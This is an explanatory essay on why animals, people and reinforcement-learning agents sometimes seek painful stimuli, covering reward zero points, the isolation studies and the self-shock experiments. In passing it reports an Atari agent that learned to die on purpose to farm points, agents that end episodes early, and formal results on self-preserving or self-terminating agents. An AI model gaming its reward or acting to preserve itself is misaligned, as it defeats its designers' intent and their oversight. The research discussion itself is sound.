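# Why agents with pleasure and pain signals sometimes seek pain: deprivation, self-stimulation and the design of artificial motivation

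## Pleasure and pain as signals, and what it means to seek pain

Most accounts of behaviour treat pleasure and pain as guides. An animal repeats what pleased it and avoids what hurt it, and engineers have built learning programs that work the same way, with numbers in place of feelings. Affect-based motivation is the general name for a control system in which internal signals standing for pleasure, pain, needs or emotions drive learning and choice. Such systems usually behave as expected, but sometimes an animal, a person or a program seeks something its signals mark as bad.

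*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an experiment in which a laser switched on cells in rats' amygdala, a brain region that helps to give events their importance, whenever the rats came near an electrified rod. The rats touched the rod, flinched and pulled away, but typically returned within seconds or minutes, even climbing over a barrier to reach it. Control rats, in which the laser did not switch on these cells, touched the rod once or twice and then kept their distance. The experiment raises the question of how an agent that pursues what its signals reward can also pursue pain.

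### Reward, return and value

The clearest account of how a reward signal steers an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At every step the program registers its situation (its state), takes an action and receives one number, the reward signal. A negative number acts as a punishment. Training pushes the program to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so the quantity that matters is the return: the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counted for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more:

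return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Suppose a robot stands in front of an electrified strip. Stepping onto the strip gives a reward of −2, the next step gives 0, and the third takes the robot to a charger and gives +10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from crossing is −2 + 0 + 8.1 = 6.1. Staying put gives 0, so the robot crosses. With γ = 0.4, the return from crossing is −2 + 0 + 1.6 = −0.4, so the robot stays where it is. The shock is −2 in both cases, and the robot's choice changes only because a lower γ gives future rewards less weight.

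The robot cannot know its return in advance, so it has to learn to estimate the return it can expect from each state onward. This estimate is called the value of the state. The robot then chooses actions based on value rather than immediate reward. This is enough to explain a good deal of apparent pain-seeking, since a painful step may lie on the best available path.

Learning runs on the prediction error. In the simplest case this is the reward received minus the reward expected. Where more rewards lie ahead the agent has to count those too, and with V for learned value the formula becomes

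error = r + γ·V(next state) − V(present state).

The agent then shifts V(present state) by a fraction of the error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the method is useful in practice because the agent can make this correction at every step, without waiting for the end of an episode. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) gives the same rule for actions, so an agent can learn what pressing a lever is worth in a given state.

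When a punishment is less bad than expected, the prediction error is positive, but that error cannot by itself make the agent seek the punishment. Suppose an agent expects a shock to give a reward of −5, but the shock gives −2 and no further rewards follow. The error is −2 − (−5) = +3. If the agent corrects its estimate by half the error each time, the estimate rises from −5 to −3.5, then to −2.75, and settles at −2. It stays negative throughout, so the shock never becomes worth seeking.

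Something close to this error seems to occur in animal brains. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering collects evidence that neurons releasing dopamine fire above their usual rate when an outcome is better than expected, and below it when the outcome is worse. The essay also reports doubts, because many dopamine neurons appear to respond to novelty or arousal instead. The similarity makes reinforcement learning a useful common language for animals and machines, but a finding about rats applies to a program only if we can state the same mechanism for both.

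### Adding needs and emotions

The learning rule does not depend on where the reward comes from. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe rewards as "abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant" to the theory. A designer can therefore reward an agent for collecting a can, scoring a point or having a full battery without changing the algorithm.

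The oldest way of tying reward to needs comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who held that bodily deficits such as hunger create drives, and that whatever reduces a drive strengthens the behaviour that came before it. Engineers have adopted this idea almost directly. The agent monitors a few important variables (power, fuel, temperature) and computes its drive, which measures how far they are from their target levels. Homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. For example, a robot with a target battery level of 100 and a current level of 40 has a drive of 60. If it charges to 55, the drive drops to 45 and the reward is +15. If the battery then runs down to 50, the reward is −5.

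Drive reduction was too narrow a theory of animal behavior. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross electrified grids to do it, while monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Designers therefore add intrinsic reward, which the agent generates from its own state, for instance for novelty or surprise. Singh and colleagues also note that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. Its brain produces the signal when it encounters food, so either can occur without the other, and in the extreme case an agent can act on the signal directly (wireheading).

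Emotions are represented less directly, usually as labels for quantities that the learner already computes. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens treats a positive learned value as resembling hope and a negative one as resembling fear, since hope anticipates a gain and fear a loss. He models joy and distress by the prediction error. This second pairing is somewhat plausible, because joy at a joke fades with repetition, as the prediction error does for a familiar outcome, and expectation affects both. But Broekens counts the labels among the field's unsolved problems. He finds two different formulas for the feeling of control equally plausible, for example, and proposes shared benchmark tasks to decide between rival labels, such as testing whether an agent's "fear" fades once the danger has gone.

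What a signal does matters more here than what it is called. Broekens distinguishes three ways an emotion can influence choice. It can change the values of actions, a setting such as how randomly the agent chooses, or the intrinsic reward. An emotion may also do none of these. For example, a robot near a cliff could display fear to inform the people around it without the fear affecting where it walks.

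### Four things called "negative"

The word "negative" can mean at least four things in this literature: damage to tissue or hardware, the firing of a pain sensor, a negative number in the reward, or felt unpleasantness. Arguments about pain-seeking tend to go wrong when they confuse these meanings. In animals, pain sensors are nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to actual or potential tissue damage, and physiologists call the whole process nociception. In medicine, "pain" means the felt unpleasantness. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to tissue damage or resembling what such damage brings. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes nociception as an input to the brain and pain as an output of it.

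The four often occur together, when a hand touches a stove for example, but any of them can occur without another:

- A sensor can fire without damage. Capsaicin, the active compound in chilli, switches on a heat receptor called TRPV1 and with it a pain pathway, as Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, explain, though the mouth is no hotter than before.
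- A sensor can fire without felt pain. *The Consciousness of Pain* cites nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia.
- Pain can occur without a sensor firing, as in the phantom limb pain that van Strien and Hollmann mention. It can also outlast the injury: *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* describes pain that persists after the tissue has healed, and chronic conditions in which doctors can demonstrate no damage at all.
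- Damage can occur without a negative reward. A robot that earns +1 for each can it collects, and nothing for the state of its gears, will grind them down at no cost to its score.
- A negative reward can occur without damage. Reducing Suffering describes a simulated cart that learns to balance a pole. The program receives 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly central, −1 when either drifts, and −1,000 when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its range. Nothing breaks, because there is nothing there to break.

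The first three do not imply that a machine feels anything. A robot may have a cracked arm, a force sensor at its limit and a reward of −1,000, but these facts don't establish whether it feels anything. The essay on Reducing Suffering argues that programs that learn from reward do matter morally, to a small but nonzero degree. It retells the pole-balancing task as a scientist punishing a small creature in a box, and remarks that doing this to a biological creature would be an outrage. Yet it also grants that learning is a different process from liking, and that much animal learning is unconscious. The case for moral concern therefore needs a further premise, that some likeness to animal reward learning is enough for a degree of feeling, and the size of the penalty is not evidence for that premise.

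The rat's flinch is good evidence that the shock was still aversive, but weaker evidence about what the rat felt. However, the association's notes to its definition rightly add that being unable to speak does not rule out pain.

### A test for seeking a negative stimulus

It helps to have a definition that relies on behaviour. An agent seeks a negative stimulus when

1. it avoids the event in ordinary conditions,
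2. it could avoid the event now, and
3. it works to get the event.

The first condition excludes events that an observer dislikes but the agent never minded. It can be applied to the individual or to its kind, and the results sometimes differ. An animal whose pain signal never came to guide its actions would not meet the condition based on its own history, but would meet it based on the history of its species. The second condition excludes events forced on the agent. The third requires that the agent has already experienced the event and makes some effort to experience it again, which excludes accident and ignorance, such as a first touch of an unfamiliar rod.

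This definition is deliberately broad. It includes the robot on the electrified strip and the rat on the grid, both of which would presumably take a painless route if they had one. To separate such cases from others, we can remove the pain, leave everything else in place and see whether the effort continues. If it does, the agent was only putting up with the pain. If the effort collapses, the pain was either part of the goal or the cause of something the agent wanted. The rats at the rod meet all three conditions, and Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that such rats largely left the rod alone once the laser was off. The comparison also gives the more surprising second result, since Warlow and colleagues saw no attraction when they paired the laser with a similar rod that gave no shock.

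People who enjoy chilli are a harder case. They meet the second and third conditions, because they could order something else and they go to some trouble to get the burn. The first condition is a problem because they eat chilli in ordinary conditions, although they avoid scalding soup, which acts on the same heat receptor. They may have avoided chilli once and come to like it later. Siebert and colleagues report that twelve people in Britain ate a spicy meal once a week for five weeks, and their ratings of its pleasantness rose.

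The burn may have become pleasant to chilli eaters, or it may have faded. In another study in the same review, chilli likers rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8, while non-eaters rated it at 15.0. *Spicy Personality*, a 2026 paper, also describes frequent eaters as feeling less burn at the same dose. But fading cannot fully explain the preference. Siebert and colleagues conclude from earlier work that desensitization occurs but is not the leading cause. Many chilli eaters also prefer a burn just short of what they can stand, which would be an odd choice if they had merely stopped noticing it. A chilli lover therefore seeks the firing of a pain sensor, but it is much less clear whether they seek anything unpleasant.

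Sad films raise the same difficulty, though no sensor is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Tragedy* presents David Hume's version of the puzzle, in which the distress seems to be part of what audiences enjoy, so a tragedy that didn't upset them wouldn't please them either. On that reading, the film passes both the test and the comparison. *The Paradox of Tragedy, or Why (Almost) All Emotions Can Be Enjoyed* denies that sadness or fear directed at fiction is, for the most part, unpleasant in itself. If so, the film fails the first condition, because the sadness people seek at the cinema is a different event from the grief they avoid in life. The question is far from settled, and Smuts (2009) discusses six families of solution in *Art and Negative Affect*. The test cannot settle it either, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether the two kinds of sadness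 count as the same event.

Consensual sadomasochism comes closer to a clear case of seeking pain. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* reports that practitioners find back pain or a broken limb as unpleasant as anyone else does, but can take pleasure in pain during play. So the same person avoids pain in one setting and seeks it in another. However, the pain itself may feel different during play, since sexual arousal raises the threshold for pain.

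### The possible explanations

Once an agent has passed the test, the question is why. There are six candidates:

- The alternative is worse. Every other course open to the agent, including doing nothing, scores lower than the painful one.
- The pain brings information or relief. The agent learns something by it, or gains from what comes after.
- Training made it a goal. In the agent's history the painful event led to reward often enough to acquire a positive value of its own.
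- Pursuit has come loose from evaluation. The event draws the agent in although its arrival is as bad as ever.
- The pain signal does not guide action. The sensor fires, and the agent may even flinch, but the signal does not alter what it does next.
- The agent controls the signal itself. It acts on its own reward channel, and the harm is a side effect or goes unrecorded.

Several of these can be true of one agent, and behaviour that seems to fit one may be a case of another. *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, a 2026 paper on pain and pleasure, cites an experiment in which people enjoyed a chocolate biscuit more just after holding a hand in ice water for 90 seconds. To an observer, someone who took up ice water for that reason would look like someone who had come to want the cold. The rats' behaviour is similarly ambiguous, because the laser might itself be a reward that they accept the shock to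 get. Nguyen and Berridge tested this and found that some rats that would not work for the laser alone still went back to the rod.

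## The zero point of reward, and choosing a punishment to end something worse

The simplest reason to choose a painful event is that every alternative is worse. A reinforcement learner compares whole futures, so it can prefer one large penalty to a long run of small ones if the large penalty ends the run. Whether it does depends on the zero point, the reward level that counts as neither good nor bad. The agent compares continuing, stopping and doing nothing against that level. A designer can easily set the zero point by accident, because in many tasks only the differences between rewards affect behaviour.

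### When the pit beats the goal

Put a robot in a corridor with a goal at one end and a pit at the other. The goal gives +1 and the pit gives −1. Reaching either one ends the episode (one complete run of the task), so no further rewards follow. The goal is n steps away and the pit m steps away, with n larger than m. Each step costs c, and there is no discounting. The two returns are

goal: 1 − n·c

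pit: −1 − m·c

The pit wins when −1 − m·c is greater than 1 − n·c. Collecting the terms in c gives (n − m)·c > 2, or

c > 2 / (n − m).

The 2 is the gap between the two endings, and n − m is the number of extra steps it takes to reach the better one. The robot chooses the pit once those extra steps cost more than the gap. With the goal 10 steps away and the pit 2 steps away, the threshold is 2/8 = 0.25:

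| Cost per step | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.2 | goal |
| 0.2 | −1 | −1.4 | goal |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 | tie |
| 0.3 | −2 | −1.6 | pit |
| 0.5 | −4 | −2 | pit |

Standing still does not help, because a step spent waiting also costs c and the waiting never ends.

With a penalty of 0.3 per step, the robot meets all three conditions for seeking a negative stimulus. It avoids the pit when the step penalty is small, it could still walk to the goal, and it makes the effort to walk to the pit. But if we replace the pit with a harmless exit worth 0, the robot goes there even more readily, for a return of −0.6. It accepted the −1 only to end the step penalties. Anything that penalizes the agent at every step can have the same effect, such as a draining battery, or boredom if the designer models it that way.

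The obvious fix is to increase the penalty for falling into the pit. If the penalty is P instead of 1, the threshold becomes (1 + P)/(n − m), so a pit worth −5 raises it from 0.25 to 0.75. The robot then avoids the pit only while the penalty per step stays below 0.75. If the goal moves further away, or something blocks the route to it, the threshold falls again.

### The same choice in a textbook grid

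Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig work through a case of this kind in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Their chapter *Making Complex Decisions* places an agent in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. Two exits, worth +1 and −1, lie one above the other on the right-hand edge. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The best behaviour depends on the reward for each ordinary square:

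| Reward per ordinary square | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to the +1 |
| −0.0221 to just below 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means bumping into walls |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits |

These are calculated optimal policies, so the agent that walks into the −1 has made no mistake. The square-by-square maps in Gao's (2021) *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* show why the starting corner is a bad place to be when each step carries a large penalty. The −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. If moves never slipped, the corridor formula would put the threshold at 2/(5 − 4) = 2. With slips, it is about 1.63.

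The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which the agent tries never to leave. When each ordinary square gives a reward even slightly above 0, the agent gains by staying, so it avoids the +1 exit as carefully as the −1 exit. In most squares, it can move in any direction that carries no risk of reaching an exit.

### Moving the zero

Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 0.3 to every reward. Each step then gives a reward of 0, the goal returns +1 and the pit −1, and the robot walks to the goal. If the designer adds 0.4 instead, each step gives +0.1. The goal then returns +2, but the robot can collect more by pacing up and down forever, which returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 even with a discount factor of 0.99. So the same robot takes the pit, takes the goal or stalls, depending only on the constant added to every reward.

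In a task that never ends, the constant would not have changed the best behaviour. Adding k to every reward raises the return of every policy by k/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) shows that the same holds for an agent with a fixed life of T steps, because every plan gains T·k. The ranking can change only when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. A plan that lasts L steps gains L·k, so a positive constant favours long plans and a negative one favours short plans.

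*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no computer could run in full. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. When all rewards are non-negative, a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death. When all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

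Martin and colleagues' proof also explains where the zero comes from. For an agent that maximises return, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 at every step forever. This 0 applies even if nobody programs it, and it stays the same when the designer adds a constant to the other rewards. Adding the constant therefore changes how dying compares with staying alive. If the designer added the same constant to the reward of the dead state, the agent would behave as before.

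### Agents that cut an episode short

The clearest practical cases come from imitation learning, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then trains on it. Some methods can produce only negative rewards, others only positive ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how negative rewards tend to make the agent end the episode as soon as it can, even without completing the task, while positive rewards give it a reason to survive but also a reason not to finish. Both faults arise because the end state is implicitly worth 0.

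Such a fault can go unnoticed if it suits the task. An agent that ends every episode early will look skilled at a game where the aim is to finish fast. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, therefore includes a pair of three-state tests. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. In one test every reward is +1, so it should stay, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards leaving does well on the second test and badly on the first.

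One fix is to treat the end of an episode as a state with its own reward. This works less well when an episode can also end without the agent completing the task, because the agent may get most of its reward from the end state either way.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to die on purpose on the first level of Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird flees a coyote. Dying let the agent replay part of that level, where it earned more points. The comparison of futures is the same as in the corridor, but the agent was pursuing a gain rather than escaping losses on the second level.

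The same experiments show how an agent can keep running into a punishment without choosing it. Saunders and colleagues declared certain events catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, and gave some agents a large penalty for each one. The penalty exceeded the best total the agents could reach, by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so that no score could make up for a catastrophe. The agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong they did so because they forgot. An agent that had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough lost what it had learned about it, and had to go back in to learn it again. In Road Runner the agent sometimes got stuck for a while in a way of playing that killed it quickly and greatly lowered its score. Anyone who watches only the behaviour could mistake either case for a preference. To show that an agent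 takes a punishment because the alternative is worse, an experimenter has to change how bad the alternative is and see whether the choice changes.

### Average reward as the zero

If the zero can do this much damage, it would help to have a principled place to put it. One proposal is the average reward that the agent expects per step, written r̄. The agent then learns from how far each reward departs from the average, and the prediction error becomes

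error = (r − r̄) + γ·V(next state) − V(present state).

If reward is measured relative to the average per step, a shock worth −1 registers as +2 when the average is −3, and an uneventful step worth 0 registers as −3 when the average is +3.

The proposal has support from both neuroscience and engineering. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* summarises a 2002 model of the brain by Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, and the dip in dopamine after a missed reward seems too small to represent a serious loss. Daw and colleagues therefore suggested that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent, with the total error equal to the dopamine signal minus the serotonin signal. In their model, serotonin also carries the running average of reward, and dopamine carries the running average of punishment. This would explain the odd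 finding that dopamine rises in response to unpleasant events.

Yael Niv, working with Daw, Dayan and others, also used the average reward rate to measure what an animal loses by acting slowly. Suppose an animal must press a lever before it can go back to receiving an average reward of ρ per second. A press that takes T seconds has an effort penalty of 1/T, since fast presses are tiring, and loses the animal ρ·T in reward. The total loss is smallest at T = 1/√ρ. An animal that expects 1 per second should take one second over the press, and an animal that expects 4 should take half a second. If ρ is zero or negative, the animal has no reason to hurry. The average therefore affects how vigorously the animal acts, which an observer can measure.

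In engineering, subtracting the average reward speeds up learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, tested a program that accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepts. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Because the task never ends, the best behaviour was the same in all five, but a standard algorithm learned very differently from one version to the next. The differences disappeared when the program subtracted a learned average from each reward. Without the subtraction, a non-zero average adds the same large offset to every value, and the program has to learn that offset along with the small differences that guide its choices. At a discount factor of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without the subtraction and 0.51 with it. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement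 Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average gains in reward rate from roughly 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm and the tasks.

Subtracting the average reward removes information about how good or bad things are overall. An agent that receives −10 at every step then gets a signal of 0, and so does an agent that receives +10 at every step. If both could stop, the first should leave and the second should stay, but the centred signal is the same for both. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where every step brings a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so wandering forever becomes as good as reaching the goal. They conclude that the method does not carry over directly to tasks that end.

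Niv's measure of vigour has a related weakness, because it assumes that the time spent pressing the lever is itself neutral. Hurrying from a freezing room into a cold one shows only that the cold room is better, not that it is pleasant.

### Indifference between going on and stopping

The rival proposal puts the zero where an agent would be indifferent between having an experience and having nothing. The agent would work to prolong its life or episode above that point and to end it below. This fits the robot in the corridor and the agent in the grid much better than the average does. To predict whether an agent will accept a punishment to get out, we need to know what it expects from staying and from being out. Subtracting the average does not help with that, because it changes no choice in an endless task and may change the task itself when the task can end.

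Indifference between continuing and stopping is less convincing as an account of what separates pleasure from pain. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* objects that this account depends too much on whether a life has a fixed length. A person who knew the exact hour of their death, and could not change it, would still find a burn different from a good meal. Simple learning programs also have no concept of death. If such a program runs for a fixed number of steps and cannot stop early, it never makes a choice that could show where its zero point is.

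An agent also cannot learn from experience what stopping is worth, because no learning takes place afterwards. The end state therefore keeps whatever value it had at the start. An agent with a miserable life will seek the end if that value is 0, but may try to stay alive if it is −1,000. The point at which the agent is indifferent between continuing and stopping thus partly depends on a number that the designer set, deliberately or by default. Experience may even mislead an agent about how likely it is to die. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its surroundings to be, and that its estimate of the danger on its present course falls towards 0 whatever the true risk.

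Researchers have also looked for a zero point in language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) places common kinds of conversation on a scale of what it calls functional wellbeing, with a measured zero point. Coding and debugging score +0.70, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04, and attempts to break the model's safety rules −1.63. When the models could end a bad experience, they tried to, as the indifference proposal would predict. The researchers do not take this as proof that the models are conscious. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues, however, that a model's readiness to leave an unpleasant conversation reveals little about how it will behave on a task, such as whether it will cheat to get a better score.

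## Too little stimulation: sensory deprivation, boredom and self-given shocks

The robot in the corridor walked into a pit because it was penalized for every step. Some people left alone in an empty room give themselves electric shocks, even though they seem to face no such penalty. If doing nothing scores zero, it should beat a shock, so either the empty room is unpleasant or the shock offers some reward. Psychologists began to look for a penalty in doing nothing in the 1950s, when they shut students in a cubicle for days at a time. Later researchers left people alone with a shock button.

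### The McGill isolation studies

The first experiments on sensory deprivation (a sharp reduction in the amount or variety of stimulation) began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, where W. H. Bexton, Woodburn Heron and T. H. Scott paid students $20 a day to do nothing. Each student lay on a bed in a small cubicle day and night, with breaks only for meals and the toilet. Macmillan's textbook illustration *Sensory Deprivation* shows the translucent visor that blurred the student's sight, the U-shaped pillow and fan that masked sounds, and the cotton gloves and long cardboard cuffs that dulled touch. The magazine Time reported that the research had a practical purpose, since people who watch an unchanging radar screen for hours often miss a blip when one appears.

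Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, put the pay at more than $7,000 a year plus room and board, far more than a student could earn elsewhere. Even so, the students stayed content for only four to eight hours, and they slept through much of that. Then they began to want stimulation of almost any kind. They whistled, sang and talked to themselves, and Havermans, Vancleef and Nederkoorn (2017), in *Verveling een negatieve emotie*, add that they tapped on the walls with their cardboard sleeves. In an early trial, the researchers let students ask for recordings. A student might ask 15 to 20 times in 30 hours for a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. Others kept asking for an old stock-market report.

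Accounts differ on how long the students lasted. Havermans and colleagues write that few could bear more than a day, while Time reported that some stayed for six days and others quit after one. Hebb mentions a student who badly needed money but gave up the $20 a day for hard labour that paid $7 or $8. He was willing to lose at least $12 a day to escape the isolation.

The isolation also seemed to affect the students' minds. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported impaired thinking, childish emotional responses, disturbed vision and hallucinations. One student saw a procession of squirrels crossing the snow with sacks on their backs.

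These studies are good evidence that people will give up a lot to escape monotony, but no student in them chose anything painful. Isolation led them to ask for dull things such as a stock-market report, which is very different from wanting a shock. The animal work that Hebb cites doesn't show pain-seeking either. R. A. Butler's rhesus monkeys learned a discrimination task when the only reward was something to look at.

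### Hebb's best level of arousal

Hebb explained the students' behaviour by proposing that anything we see, hear or feel both gives us information that guides behaviour and arouses the brain through a slower, more diffuse pathway in the brain stem. Without that arousal, sensory signals reach the sensory areas of the brain but go no further. Very high arousal also disrupts behaviour, as when people in a burning building cannot move. Hebb concluded that a middle level works best, and that anything that raises low arousal or lowers high arousal is rewarding.

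Hebb drew a curve and gave no formula, but we can restate his idea as a drive to keep arousal at a target level. Suppose the target is 5, a shock raises arousal by 3, and the shock's pain has a value of −2.

- An under-stimulated agent starts at 2, so its drive is 3. The shock brings arousal to 5 and the drive to 0. The homeostatic reward is +3, and after the pain the total is +1.
- A well-stimulated agent starts at 5, so its drive is 0. The shock brings arousal to 8 and the drive to 3. The homeostatic reward is −3, and after the pain the total is −5.

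So the under-stimulated agent should take the same shock that the other should avoid. A violent shock that raised arousal by 8 would repel both, because it would bring even the under-stimulated agent to 10, further from the target than it started. This matches Hebb's claim that the same kind of stimulation can attract when mild and repel when strong, which he thought explained why people enjoy thrillers, risky sports and difficult card games.

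Hebb also described an experiment in a city school, where about 600 pupils learned one day that they no longer had to do any work. The punishment for disturbing others was being sent out to play. Within a day or two, all of them found that they preferred working, within limits, to doing nothing.

One weakness of the theory is that, as Hebb admitted, only some mild threats are attractive, and he could not yet give rules for which ones. It is also doubtful that boredom is simply low arousal. University of Waterloo's *Why boredom is anything but boring* (2016) notes that some studies link boredom to a falling heart rate and others to a rising one, perhaps because researchers bore people in different ways. Even if the theory is right, it explains why a bored person wants stimulation, but not why they would accept a painful kind when a harmless kind is available.

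### The panic button

Some of the distress in the isolation studies may have come from what the students expected. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, tested this by keeping the signs of a dangerous experiment and leaving out the deprivation. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours. The students could walk around and hear footsteps, cars and birdsong. They had a sandwich, iced water and an optional addition task.

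Ten of the students first met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked whether they had a history of fainting. They saw a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray", signed a forbidding release form and learned that they could get out by pressing a red alarm button. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them they were controls and could leave by knocking on the window.

The students with the alarm button had many more of the symptoms that researchers had blamed on sensory deprivation. Some said the walls were wavering, or the buzz of the light swelled until it sounded like a jackhammer. After the first hour they became restless, and Orne and Scheibe thought they looked as if they were "almost being tortured". They also did worse on most of the before-and-after tests. Of 14 scores, 13 differed in the expected direction, though only 6 differed significantly, by a lenient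 statistical standard.

This casts most doubt on the hallucinations and the poor test results from McGill. Its implications for the students' wish to leave are less clear. Orne and Scheibe believed that the discomfort in their own experiment was real, and one student pressed the alarm button. Expectation may therefore have made the McGill cubicle worse, and the student who left for hard labour may have been escaping partly from his own apprehension. But expectation does not easily explain why anyone would ask for a stock-market report repeatedly. Orne and Scheibe also pointed out that they had not reduced anyone's sensory input, so their results could not show what a real reduction does.

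Later research supported a weaker version of the McGill findings. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, a 1966 report for the US Army, found that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle affected many aspects of behaviour. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, looked back on about 1,000 articles. The first follow-up studies were largely exploratory and confirmed most of the McGill findings, but they also found that isolation improved performance on some tests. Later studies separated the possible causes and found that confinement and sensory restriction could each produce many of the classic effects, while lack of company mattered relatively little.

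Low stimulation can also be pleasant. Some early researchers immersed people in a tank of water at body temperature, and commercial flotation centres now sell a gentler version as a way to relax. This doesn't necessarily contradict the deprivation findings. A float usually lasts about an hour, and the McGill students were still content after four hours. People who float have also chosen to do it, expect to enjoy it and know when it will end.

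### Fifteen minutes alone with a shock button

*Challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson, 2014) reports eleven studies that suggest even fifteen minutes in a plain room can bother people, although students can lie in a cubicle for hours before they mind. In most of the studies, people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. Laboratory participants rated their enjoyment at an average of 5.12 on a nine-point scale, close to the middle. In a small comparison at home, 15 people who only thought gave an average rating of 3.20, while 15 who could read, listen to music or browse the web gave 6.87.

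In the tenth study, students first tried several pleasant and unpleasant things, including an electric shock. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to have each one again, or to avoid it. Next they were told to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could press a button to get the shock again, and the researchers stressed that doing so was entirely up to them.

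Wilson counted only the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock. Of these, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did so 190 times. The other men gave themselves zero to four shocks, and the women zero to nine. Wilson suggests that men shocked themselves more because they tend to seek strong sensations. He concludes that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they gave themselves a shock they had wanted to avoid.

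Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, went through the same data and disagreed. They made four main points:

- Most participants (57%) took no shock, and only 17% took more than two.
- The shock was hardly painful. Even those who would pay to avoid it rated it at 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral.
- Those who took shocks enjoyed the 15 minutes about as much as those who did not, and on average both found the time somewhat enjoyable.
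- Of the 18 people who shocked themselves, 14 gave some kind of curiosity or interest as a reason, and only 4 mentioned boredom.

Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that participants already knew what the shock felt like, so they had little left to be curious about. They added that the enjoyment ratings covered the whole period, including the shocks, so someone whose boredom was relieved by a shock might well end up as satisfied as someone who had never been bored. This answers the third point well, but the reply on curiosity is weaker. One participant wanted to know whether the second shock would hurt as much as the first, and having felt it once does not settle that. Wilson and colleagues also make the reasonable point that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often rationalisations.

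### When a shock is worth taking

The dispute is easier to follow if we write down what the boredom explanation requires. Say that a shock costs s, that boredom costs b per minute, and that the shock lifts the boredom for k minutes. The shock is worth taking when

b·k > s.

Suppose a shock causes 3 units of discomfort and relieves boredom for two minutes. A person whose boredom causes 2 units of discomfort per minute should take the shock, because it spares them 4 units, but someone whose boredom causes 1 unit per minute should not, because it spares them only 2.

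Here b is how much more an occupied minute is worth than an idle one, so the idle minute does not have to be unpleasant. If an idle minute is worth +1 and an occupied one +3, then b is 2, and the person takes the shock even though sitting idle was tolerable. The enjoyment ratings that Fox and colleagues cite are evidence against Wilson's claim that thinking is aversive, but they do not rule out boredom as a reason for the shocks.

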